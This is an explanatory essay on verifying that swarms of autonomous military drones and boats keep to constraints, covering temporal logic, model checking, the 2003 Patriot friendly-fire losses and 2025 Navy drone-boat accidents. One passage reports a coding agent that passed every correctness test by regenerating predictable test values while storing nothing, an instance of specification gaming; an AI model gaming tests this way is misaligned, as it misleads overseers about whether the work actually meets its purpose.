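# Verifying that groups of autonomous military agents keep to their constraints

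## What it means to verify a group of military agents

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. Armed forces now use such agents in the air, on the water and in headquarters software, increasingly in groups. Computer scientists use the term multi-agent system for a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether they cooperate or oppose each other. The people responsible for the group usually set constraints, which are things the agents must never do or must always do. For example, a drone swarm may have to keep away from a hospital or wait for an officer's permission before it attacks.

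Verification means showing that a system, or a mathematical model of it, satisfies a precise written version of its constraints. Directive 3000.09, the United States policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires verification and realistic testing before fielding. How much anyone can verify depends heavily on how the agents make decisions.

### Three kinds of agent

The oldest kind of agent follows written rules. A programmer writes instructions such as "if another aircraft approaches head-on, turn right", and the agent applies them to the information it has stored about the world. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster write that these agents have explicit reasons for their choices, which an engineer can inspect. They also note that the physics of flight allows a huge and possibly infinite range of situations, but the part of the program that makes the important choices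 usually works with a short list of options and yes-or-no signals, such as whether the fuel has dropped below a threshold. This means a computer can go through the options and signals one by one.

Other agents take their decisions from a neural network, which is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers. Nobody writes the behaviour down. Engineers run a training process that changes the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score in simulation. Training works for tasks that are too hard to write rules for, such as recognising a truck under trees, but engineers cannot tell from the numbers why the network chose one output over another. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of specialists in the field, rule-based designs are often more transparent and easier to verify, but learned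 ones typically scale better.

The newest agents use a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Software around the model supplies a memory, a set of tools and a loop that feeds each result back in. An officer can type an order in ordinary English and the agent works out the steps, which creates a new way to fail. *AeroEval* (2026), a study of drone missions that AI systems write from a user's request, warns that the program may misread the task before anyone can examine how the drone flies. The same order can also produce different plans on different runs, and an agent with a memory may behave differently from how it did in tests a few days earlier.

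Real systems combine different kinds of software. A language model might turn an order into a search plan, a neural network might label objects in a camera image, and written rules might control weapon release. A proof about the release rules then covers only those rules, not the search plan or the image labels.

### Ten drones and five constraints

Suppose that ten drones search an area for enemy vehicles and may attack what they find. Their commander sets five constraints:

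1. Protected zone: no drone enters a marked zone around a hospital.
2. Separation: the drones keep at least 50 metres apart.
3. Authorisation: a drone attacks only while it holds a current human authorisation, and only one drone holds that authorisation at a time.
4. Abort: every drone obeys an abort order within ten seconds.
5. Civilian objects: no drone attacks a civilian object.

Some of these constraints are much closer than others to things a computer can measure. Position and distance are numbers, an authorisation is a software record, and an abort order is a message with a deadline. But "civilian object" is a legal category that depends partly on how people are using a building, and engineers have great trouble writing such law as rules for software.

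A specification is a constraint stated precisely enough for a person or program to decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it. For example, "stay away from the hospital" has to be restated as something like "the drone's position never lies inside the polygon with these corner coordinates." Every method of checking requires a specification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a proof needs a property to prove, a test needs a standard for passing, and a program that supervises a machine in use needs a condition to monitor. The information needed to write all three tends to be scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations.

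### From intention to specification to behaviour

AI researchers use the word alignment for the match between what a system does and what people wanted from it. The match can fail because the specification does not capture what people intend, or because the system does not follow the specification. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the terms outer and inner alignment for a version of this split in trained systems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) offers more convenient terms for the things that have to match: the designers' wishes, the blueprint they build from and the behaviour that results. Here, a drone's departures from its blueprint include those caused by programming errors or a dead radio, as well as those caused by a badly learned goal.

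A specification can easily differ from what its writers intended. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists four causes: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. All four are present in the five constraints. The protected zone keeps out the drones but not their munitions, which a drone could release from just outside the boundary (omission). "Current" authorisation could mean one minute old or one hour old (ambiguity). A drone with the zone on its left and a neighbour drifting towards it on its right may have to break one rule to keep the other, and the list gives neither priority (conflict). If the hospital's staff move their patients to a school down the road, the polygon protects an empty building (change).

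Verification would catch very little of this, because it checks only whether the behaviour satisfies the specification. Engineers use the term validation for showing that the specification and the system serve what people actually intended. An example from Krentsel and colleagues, who write about coding agents rather than weapons, shows the difference. An agent told to speed up a data store delivered a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. But the test values were predictable, so the new program regenerated them on request and had stopped storing anything. The requirements omitted the obvious point that a store must keep what its users put in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls behaviour that exploits a flawed specification "specification gaming" and describes it as very common across many types of AI system.

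Krentsel and colleagues think that even with more careful drafting, nobody can generally certify the gap as closed. People can often judge a concrete case more readily than they can state the rule behind it, they discover what they want partly by watching the system work, and they cannot judge every possible situation in advance. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but these difficulties seem unlikely to be any easier to avoid on a battlefield. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which also concerns software written by AI agents, likewise argues that checking a program against its specification closes only the gap between the two, and that humans have to approve the specification itself.

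So verification can close the gap between specification and behaviour, but a proof covers only a model of the drones and their surroundings. Suppose the model includes a position error of at most five metres, and an opponent feeds the drones a false satellite signal that shifts their position by 300 metres. A drone can then end up over the hospital even though the proof is still valid. For this reason, many specifications have two parts, an assumption and a guarantee, as Farrell and colleagues explain. For the ten drones, the assumption might be that position error stays below five metres and every abort message arrives within two seconds, and the guarantee might be that no drone enters the zone and every drone breaks off in time. The commander who has to rely on these conditions can then at least see them.

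Fisher and colleagues go further and prove claims about an agent's choices instead of their outcomes. They prove that a rule-based agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. An agent "believes" a statement only in the sense that its stored information contains it. They regard this proof as the most important thing to establish, because it separates a machine that knowingly picks a dangerous option from one that acts on bad information. That distinction would be useful to an accident investigator, but it does less for the people in the hospital. Fisher and colleagues treat the accuracy of the agent's information as a separate task, which their method leaves to others.

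### Safety properties and liveness properties

The choice of proof method depends on the kind of statement being proved. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve danger. For example, "the drone never transmits on channel four" is a safety property.

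Engineers write both in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. The first half of the authorisation constraint looks like this:

□ (attack → authorised)

The square means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that whenever the drone is attacking, it holds a current authorisation. The rule that only one drone may hold the authorisation needs a separate formula. This kind of rule is called mutual exclusion and is a standard example of a safety property. Liveness properties use a diamond, which means "at some future moment".

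*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness properties exact. A system violates a safety property at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. With a liveness property, the required event could still happen, whatever has happened so far.

The requirement that every drone obey the abort order within ten seconds is a safety property, because a drone still attacking in the eleventh second has broken the rule and the flight log will show it. Without the deadline, the rule would require only that every drone obey eventually, and no test flight, however long, could prove a violation, because the drone might still obey later.

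All five constraints are safety properties. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so ten drones that never leave their crates would keep all five constraints. The commander therefore has to add at least one liveness property, for example that the drones eventually search the whole area, or that an authorisation eventually reaches a drone once an officer has granted it. The two kinds of property can conflict, since a wider margin around the hospital makes the protected zone easier to respect but the search harder to finish.

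### Why groups are harder

One way to verify a safety property is model checking, a computer search through every state that a model can reach, which ends in a proof or a counterexample. This can be easy for a single drone. If the map is divided into 100 positions and the drone has five modes, for example searching, moving, waiting, attacking and returning, there are 100 × 5 = 500 states. Each additional drone multiplies the total by 500, because any of its states can occur with any combination of the others' states. Ten drones therefore have 500¹⁰, or about 10²⁷, combined states, and a computer that examined a billion of them a second would need roughly 31 billion years to check them all.

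Fisher and colleagues describe one way to avoid checking every combination of the agents' states. The verifier checks each agent separately, under stated assumptions about the others, and then combines the results by logical deduction. For ten drones with 500 states each, this means checking 5,000 states, plus any needed to represent incoming messages. That is far fewer than the number of combinations, but someone must also show that each check's assumptions about the other nine drones hold.

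The number of interactions to check also grows quickly, because the separation constraint applies to every pair of drones. A group of n drones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The drones' computers also do not run in step, so if two drones each carry out ten operations, those operations can interleave in 184,756 orders. With ten drones, there are about 10⁹² orders. Lamport concluded in 1977 that this makes exhaustive testing impossible for programs that run side by side, and that a program of this kind that has not been proved correct probably contains subtle errors that cause occasional, mysterious failures.

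Lost messages produce that sort of error. Suppose drone 3 holds the authorisation and has to pass it to drone 7. If drone 3 sends it and keeps its own copy until drone 7 replies, both drones hold the authorisation in the meantime, which breaks the authorisation constraint. If the reply gets lost, this can go on indefinitely. If drone 3 deletes its copy first and the message gets lost, neither drone holds the authorisation. This keeps the constraint, but an attack that an officer has approved never takes place. A tester with good radio reception might fly the drones for weeks without noticing either problem.

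Verification also has to account for an enemy who interferes deliberately. An opponent who jams the radio will do so during the handover if he can work out when it comes, so the verifier can't treat a lost message as a random event, as ordinary engineering can. A loss rate measured on a quiet test range has little bearing on this case. The verifier instead has to let the opponent in the model make any move within his power, and check the constraints against all of them. The result covers only the moves the verifier listed.

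Groups can also show emergent behaviour, which no single agent shows alone. For example, every drone in a group might be programmed to move away from any neighbour that comes too close. A drone flying alone under this rule never strays, but when ten fly in a line beside the protected zone, a gust that pushes the outermost drone inward can set off a chain of movements until the drone at the other end crosses the boundary. In *Verification of NASA Emergent Systems*, Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues studied this problem in a proposed swarm of 1,000 small spacecraft for exploring the asteroid belt. They rejected simulation as the sole means of verification, because an undesirable behaviour may exist without ever appearing in a simulated run. Of the mathematical methods they surveyed, only two had ever been used to analyse the emergent behaviour of swarms.

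Much engineering relies on testing a system's parts, then testing the assembled system, and using the results for the parts as evidence about the whole. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires each part to behave in the assembly much as it did alone, and engineers to know how the parts affect one another. This approach is less reliable for a group of agents, because each agent receives inputs from the others that may look nothing like what its testers supplied.

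### What each kind of evidence can conclude

Four kinds of evidence can help show that the ten drones will keep their constraints. The table ranks them by how strong a conclusion each supports within its own limits.

| Kind of evidence | What it can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every behaviour of the model satisfies the specification | That the model matches the real drones, surroundings and enemy |
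| Runtime enforcement | The system will not take an action that the enforcing program can recognise and block in time | Anything about rules it cannot measure, or that the mission will succeed |
| Test | What happened in these trials and, with enough of them, a limit on the failure rate in similar conditions | Anything about conditions that nobody tried |
| Argument | Why the other evidence supports a claim about the system in use | Anything that the evidence beneath it does not support |

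Proof comes first because it covers situations that nobody thought of, so long as the model contains them. Runtime enforcement doesn't require predicting how the agent reasons. A small program checks the agent's decisions before they reach the machinery and blocks, for example, a weapon release without authorisation. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that such checks apply to every real run but find an error only when something triggers it. Enforcement suits safety properties because each violation happens at a definite moment, but the program has to act before that moment. Two drones that approach each other at a combined 40 metres per second, and need three seconds to turn away, must begin the turn about 170 metres apart to keep their 50-metre separation. For constraints on civilian objects, the program is no more reliable than the sensor and software that identify the object.

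Testing examines the real machine, which a proof does not, but it can cover only some of the situations the machine may meet. If the drones complete 300 flights without entering the protected zone, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one flight in a hundred, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit holds only if the flights are independent of one another and resemble future flights, and an opponent has every reason to make future flights different. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) also cautions that a high rate of success at a task does not show that a robot kept every constraint on a particular occasion.

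Argument ranks last because it adds no new observations, but it is always needed. Engineers set it out in an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence about a system to a claim about its behaviour in use. Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. They worry most about cases that have a claim and evidence but poor reasoning, because these look like assurance without providing it.

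For the authorisation constraint, the claim might be that no drone in this operation will attack without a current authorisation. The evidence could include a proof of the handover procedure, a program that blocks unauthorised weapon releases, 300 test flights and a set of radio measurements. The reasoning has to show why the model in the proof matches the radios on the drones, and why the conditions on the test range resemble those of the operation. If the radio measurements were taken without jamming, the case lacks evidence of how the radios behave under jamming, and a better proof of the handover procedure will not supply it.

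## Patriot in 2003 and the drone boats of 2025: failures between working parts

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In US Navy trials in 2025, uncrewed boats collided, capsized a support vessel and stopped together at sea. A Patriot battery is highly automated and its missiles share the sky with thousands of other machines, though it has a human crew and isn't a swarm. Like a group of agents, it can fail even when most of its equipment and people do what their tests and training require.

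### The Tornado

In Iraq, Patriot's main job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's Board of Inquiry found. Patriot's computer classified targets by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a failure to answer a radio challenge. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been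 much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The radio challenge is part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft reply automatically to a signal. The battery sent a challenge in Mode 4, the encrypted form, and the Tornado did not reply. Its IFF had passed a check before engine start, but the Board concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew had no reason to follow the procedures for aircraft without working IFF. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted form, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if a power failure had silenced the whole system.

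The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. This left them with a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic, and the Board believed it might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. One missing set of equipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards that appear independent, the wider air picture and the second form of IFF.

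The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined.

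Judging by the Board's findings, a test of one part in isolation could have caught some of these problems:

| Link in the chain | Could a test of that part alone have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Broad classification criteria | Yes, if testers had fed the computer the flight paths of friendly aircraft coming in to land |
| Silent IFF failure on the Tornado | Yes, if engineers had cut the power and looked for a cockpit warning |
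| Missing Mode 1 codes | No, but an inspection of the battery before it began operating could have |
| Missing communications equipment | No, because the equipment was not there to test |
| Crew's trust in the classification | Only if the test had included convincing false alarms |
| Return route that ignored the Patriot batteries | No, because the danger came from the route and the batteries' positions together |

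The crew's rules of engagement allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the target met every criterion for one. Their commanders obviously also intended them to spare friendly aircraft, but the rules were too weak to ensure this, as the Board concluded. This was therefore mainly a failure of validation, since verifying the crew's actions against the rules would have found no violation.

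### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado's loss. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's efforts after the shootdowns to make its operators more vigilant. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but crews put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

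In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, used for the last part of its flight, had no ballistic missile to find, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

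No launcher fired while it was on standby, as the designers intended. But the commanders wanted a human decision before each shot, and standby did not guarantee one. It only delayed the shot until someone changed the setting. Separate tests of the launchers and of automatic mode would have missed this problem. To find it, a tester would have had to give the order to a battalion with its batteries in automatic mode and its launchers on standby.

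An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and blames hindsight bias, because the crews had followed their training and done what their commanders encouraged.

### What the Army could have known

Some of the weaknesses had shown up before the war. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had revealed errors in how Patriot classified targets. Software upgrades did not fully correct the errors, and operators' training did not include information about them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

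Hawley also says he warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that an Army investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. He is describing his own foresight, and it is much easier to warn about automation in general than to forecast a particular chain of events. Still, the test results and exercises suggest the Army had enough information to look for problems.

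Patriot's results against ballistic missiles, its main target, gave little reason to look for problems. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But about 41,000 friendly flights took place around those nine engagements. The Board thought that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

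The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful that this would work, because people are bad at staying alert for rare events and at judging when to intervene. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. The Board also counted a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. More control for Patriot's operators would not have prevented that, so the Board's other recommendation, better identification and information sharing between systems, seems at least as important.

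### Three trials of drone boats

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones. One was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a speedboat about five metres long made by BlackSea Technologies. The defence companies L3Harris and Anduril supplied competing software to steer such boats. Three trials went wrong between May and July 2025. There has been no public inquiry into them like the one into the Tornado, and much of the evidence comes from journalists and their anonymous sources.

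In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. Not all 30 necessarily idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, gives the number as more than a dozen.

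The accounts agree that the software failed but differ on how serious the failure was. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the Navy and warned of possible deaths unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes the company's reply, in which it acknowledged a software fault that forced crews to tow several boats ashore and said the fault was fixed before testing resumed. Anduril argued that such faults should appear in large exercises, which bring together systems built on different assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of finding the fault in a trial, but it does not answer the sailors' complaint that the company had misguided the Navy.

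On 23 June a GARC capsized the boat that was towing it out of a Californian harbour and threw the captain into the water. He declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said the GARC had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused the command.

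Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. Once the mode was on, the L3Harris software required the GARC to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, including the towboat it was still tied to. The GARC sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, then turned back towards it for reasons that remain unclear. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. The boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

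The boats had at least two specifications. One required autonomy to stay off until they were well out to sea, and the operator's mistake led to a violation of that rule. The other, the 80-metre rule, was sensible in open water but impossible to satisfy on a short tow rope. The designers could have found this conflict without a trial by checking all four combinations of towed or free and autonomy on or off, including the dangerous case of a towed boat with its autonomy on.

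In July a boat built by Saronic stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported in August 2025 after obtaining videos of the crash. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the BlackSea boat approaching at high speed, riding up on a wave and apparently continuing on course after the crash.

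A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both the June and July incidents, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the moving boat had a rule about keeping its distance or any information that the other had stopped. The officials did know about the stalled boat before the impact.

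Two people also told Reuters that the Pentagon had paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris after the collision. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract and said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause doesn't show that L3Harris's software caused the crash. By March 2026 the United States was using GARCs in its conflict with Iran, and NDTV carried a report that one had become inoperable during another test in the Middle East.

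### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers often give a vehicle a fail-safe, a default action for when something goes wrong. Stopping is a natural choice for a boat because a stationary boat is unlikely to ram anything and its operators have more time to find the fault. The idling in May looks like a fail-safe, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether it was one.

A boat whose fail-safe is to stop becomes an obstacle to the boats behind it. Suppose boats travel in a line at 15 metres per second and all need the same distance to brake. If the first boat brakes and the second takes four seconds to react, the second covers 60 metres before it begins to slow, so it will hit the first if the gap between them was smaller than that. Each boat might pass a test of its own fail-safe. But the second boat's safety depends on an assumption about the first, such as that it will keep moving or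 give warning before it stops, and the first boat's fail-safe breaks that assumption.

A shared fault can also stop many vehicles at once. If each of 30 boats had a 1% chance of stopping on a mission, and the stops were independent, twelve or more would stop together on fewer than one in ten quadrillion missions. But if all 30 carry the same faulty configuration, one error can stop them all. This risk is almost impossible to estimate from the reliability of a single boat.

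An opponent could exploit the same weakness. If the ten drones from the running example hover whenever they lose their satellite signal, an enemy with a jammer can halt all of them wherever he chooses.

The response to the F/A-18's loss shows that stopping a whole group also carries risks. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, though fortunately no more ballistic missiles came.

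So a fail-safe for a group needs its own specification, which has to state how a stopping vehicle warns its neighbours, what they do next and who takes over its tasks. The specification also has to cover the restart, since the launcher that destroyed the F/A-18 fired when its crew took it off standby.

### How often such failures occur

Neither set of incidents gives a reliable failure rate. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war, of which two hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. There were 41,000 friendly flights, so the same two losses amount to about one in 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, which would make the rate per observation far smaller. The rate per engagement matters to an officer deciding whether to trust a launch, and the rate per flight matters to a pilot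 deciding whether to fly. Both rest on two events in one short war, and a different mix of aircraft and missiles could change them greatly.

For the boats, even the number of trials is unknown. Journalists heard about these three because something went wrong, and uneventful trials rarely make the news. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the failures of its products were isolated examples across hundreds of tests, while the company's own reply, as The Daily Upside reports, referred to thousands. Both figures cover the company's products in general, so neither can be used to calculate a failure rate for the boats. That would require a record of every trial, with the number of boats, the software version and the conditions at sea.

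## Model checking of rule-based drones and swarms

The designers of the drone boats could have found the conflict that capsized the towboat by checking four combinations of settings on paper. Model checking does the same for systems with thousands or billions of combinations. It suits agents that follow written rules, because the rules determine what each agent can do next.

### How the search works

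An engineer gives the model checker a model and a property. The model consists of variables, their starting values and the moves that can change them. The property is usually written in temporal logic.

To check a safety property, the program starts from the initial state, tries every possible move and stores each new state that results. It repeats this from every stored state until no new ones appear. If all the stored states satisfy the property, the program has proved the property for the model. If one of them violates it, the program prints the moves that led there. Engineers often find this counterexample more useful than a proof because it shows them what to repair.

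For a liveness property such as "the drones eventually search the whole area", the program instead looks for a loop that the model could repeat forever without the required event happening.

### One authorisation, two holders

Suppose a base can give the sole authorisation to attack to either of two drones, A and B, and the radio link to A is unreliable. The model needs four variables: the holder in the base's record (nobody, A or B), whether A has a copy of the authorisation, whether B has one, and whether the link to A works. These allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Four rules govern the moves:

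1. If its record shows nobody and the link to A works, the base may give the authorisation to A.
2. If its record shows nobody, the base may give the authorisation to B.
3. If its record shows A, the base may revoke the authorisation. It clears its record and sends A a message, and A deletes its copy if the link works.
4. The link to A may fail at any time, and it does not recover.

The property is that both drones never hold the authorisation at once:

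□ ¬(A holds ∧ B holds)

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". At the start nobody holds the authorisation and the link works. One move from there leads to three new states: A holds the authorisation, B holds it, or the link has failed. A second move adds two more states, and a third and fourth add one each. The model can therefore reach eight of the 24 combinations. Seven satisfy the property, and this is the shortest route to the eighth:

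| Step | Event | Base's record | A has a copy | B has a copy | Link to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Nobody | No | No | Works |
| 1 | Base gives the authorisation to A | A | Yes | No | Works |
| 2 | Link fails | A | Yes | No | Failed |
| 3 | Base revokes, but the message gets lost | Nobody | Yes | No | Failed |
| 4 | Base gives the authorisation to B | B | Yes | Yes | Failed |

The base's record never shows more than one holder, so a test of the base's software alone would find nothing wrong. A model without the fourth rule would also pass, because it could reach only three states, all harmless. The proof would be valid, but it would not help a commander whose enemy has a jammer.

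### An authorisation that expires

One repair is to give each authorisation an end time. A deletes its copy when its own clock reaches that time, whether or not it has heard from the base. If the base loses contact with A, the base waits until A's authorisation has expired before giving one to B.

This works only if A's clock lags behind the base's by no more than a known limit, e. A deletes its copy when its own clock reads the end time, T, and the base's clock then reads T + e at most. The base can therefore authorise B once its own clock reads T + e. For example, with an end time of 12:10 and a limit of two seconds, the base can authorise B at 12:10:02. But if A's clock is actually five seconds slow, both drones hold the authorisation for three seconds.

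The repair therefore relies on clock error having a known bound instead of on messages arriving. This is a better assumption because engineers can measure clock error before take-off, and a jammer cannot slow a clock by blocking messages. An opponent might still interfere with a drone that sets its clock by satellite, since a false signal can shift the time as well as the position. The message also has to give an end time instead of a duration. With a limit of "ten minutes from receipt", an opponent could extend the authorisation by delaying the message.

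The drawback is that no other drone can attack until A's authorisation runs out. Shorter authorisations reduce the wait but need more frequent renewal, which gives a jammer more chances to interrupt a legitimate attack. The specification also has to define when an attack ends. If A releases a missile one second before its authorisation expires, the missile may still be flying when B receives authorisation.

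### A drone that follows the Rules of the Air

Webster, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to a more realistic agent in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The British Rules of the Air contain about 15,000 words, and many of the rules depend on vague ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. The researchers chose three rules that they could state precisely. An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must turn only left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. The two turning rules can conflict. The taxiing rule has the same form as the authorisation constraint.

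The first model had four parts: a decision-making program, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller. It left out the landscape and the physics of flight. The sensor unit and navigation manager sent alerts at arbitrary moments, so the model checker SPIN covered alerts in every possible order. SPIN checked each of the three rules in milliseconds, and the model satisfied them all.

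They then wrote a more capable agent in Gwendolen, a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The agent had 44 plans, and checking one rule took minutes or hours. To test whether the method would catch a realistic mistake, they removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. The model checker found the resulting fault, in which the aircraft began to turn right to avoid an oncoming aircraft, then turned left because it was near an aerodrome.

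Next they added plans for an oncoming aircraft that is visibly about to turn left. Turning right would then make a collision more likely, so their agent turns left and breaks the rule as written. The researchers changed the specification to allow this, arguing that a good human pilot would do the same. This seems sensible, but the proof is then about a rule that they wrote themselves. A regulator would have to approve the new wording before the proof could count as evidence of compliance.

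The proofs for the Gwendolen agent, like those that Fisher and colleagues describe, concern only the agent's beliefs. They would still hold if the agent collided with an aircraft that the sensor never reported.

### From one aircraft to a swarm

ANTS, NASA's proposed swarm for exploring the asteroid belt, raised harder problems. About 80 per cent of its 1,000 spacecraft would have been workers carrying one instrument each, while others led teams or relayed messages. The planners expected to lose 60 to 70 per cent of the swarm, so a useful proof would have had to hold for whatever number survived.

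Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, in *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, tried four mathematical notations on part of the mission, mainly a team leader's software. One of them, Communicating Sequential Processes, was good at exposing race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which messages arrive. Engineers could also convert it easily into input for a model checker. But it offered no way to evaluate the behaviour of the whole swarm.

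Another notation, WSCCS, attaches a frequency and a priority to each action. The researchers gave the leader 14 possible actions and calculated that it would eventually spend a third of its time communicating, a third reasoning and a third processing data. This prediction follows from frequencies they chose themselves and describes only one leader. Rouff and colleagues concluded that none of the four notations was sufficient and proposed merging them. Their assessment ended with partial specifications, so it provides no evidence that ANTS was verifiable.

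Researchers in Britain began with a much simpler swarm. In 2005 Winfield, Sa and colleagues used temporal logic to specify how a group of wirelessly connected robots should behave. Dixon, Winfield and Fisher later applied model checking to the alpha algorithm, a set of rules that keeps robots together without a leader or a map. Each robot counts the others within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold called alpha, the robot turns back, and once the count recovers it picks a new direction at random. They checked whether the swarm stays connected, as Dixon (2015) explains in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*. Engineers had already tested the algorithm on real robots, and the study showed how model checking's exhaustive search could help analyse and refine it.

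The swarm in that study had only two or three robots, as Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*. It was this small because each added robot multiplies the number of combined states. On an eight-by-eight grid, three robots that can each face in four directions already have about 17 million combined states.

Even a perfect result for three robots would not rule out an important failure in larger swarms. Suppose alpha is one, so that a robot turns back only when it has no neighbours. Four robots can then split into two pairs that drift apart for ever, because each robot still has one neighbour and so none turns back. Three robots cannot split this way, because any split leaves one robot alone, and that robot turns back.

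One way to check larger groups is to remove duplicate states. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) proposed recording the robots' positions relative to a reference instead of as fixed points on the grid. Two robots on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges wrap round have 4,096 pairs of positions but only 64 relative ones. This suits connectedness and separation, which depend only on the robots' relative positions. It helps much less with the protected zone, because the hospital stays in one place and the robots' absolute positions matter.

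### Proofs for any number of drones

A commander may launch ten drones and have seven left an hour later. Checking each group size separately would be slow and would still leave larger groups unchecked. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this by finding a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking one system of that size shows whether systems of every size keep to their constraints.

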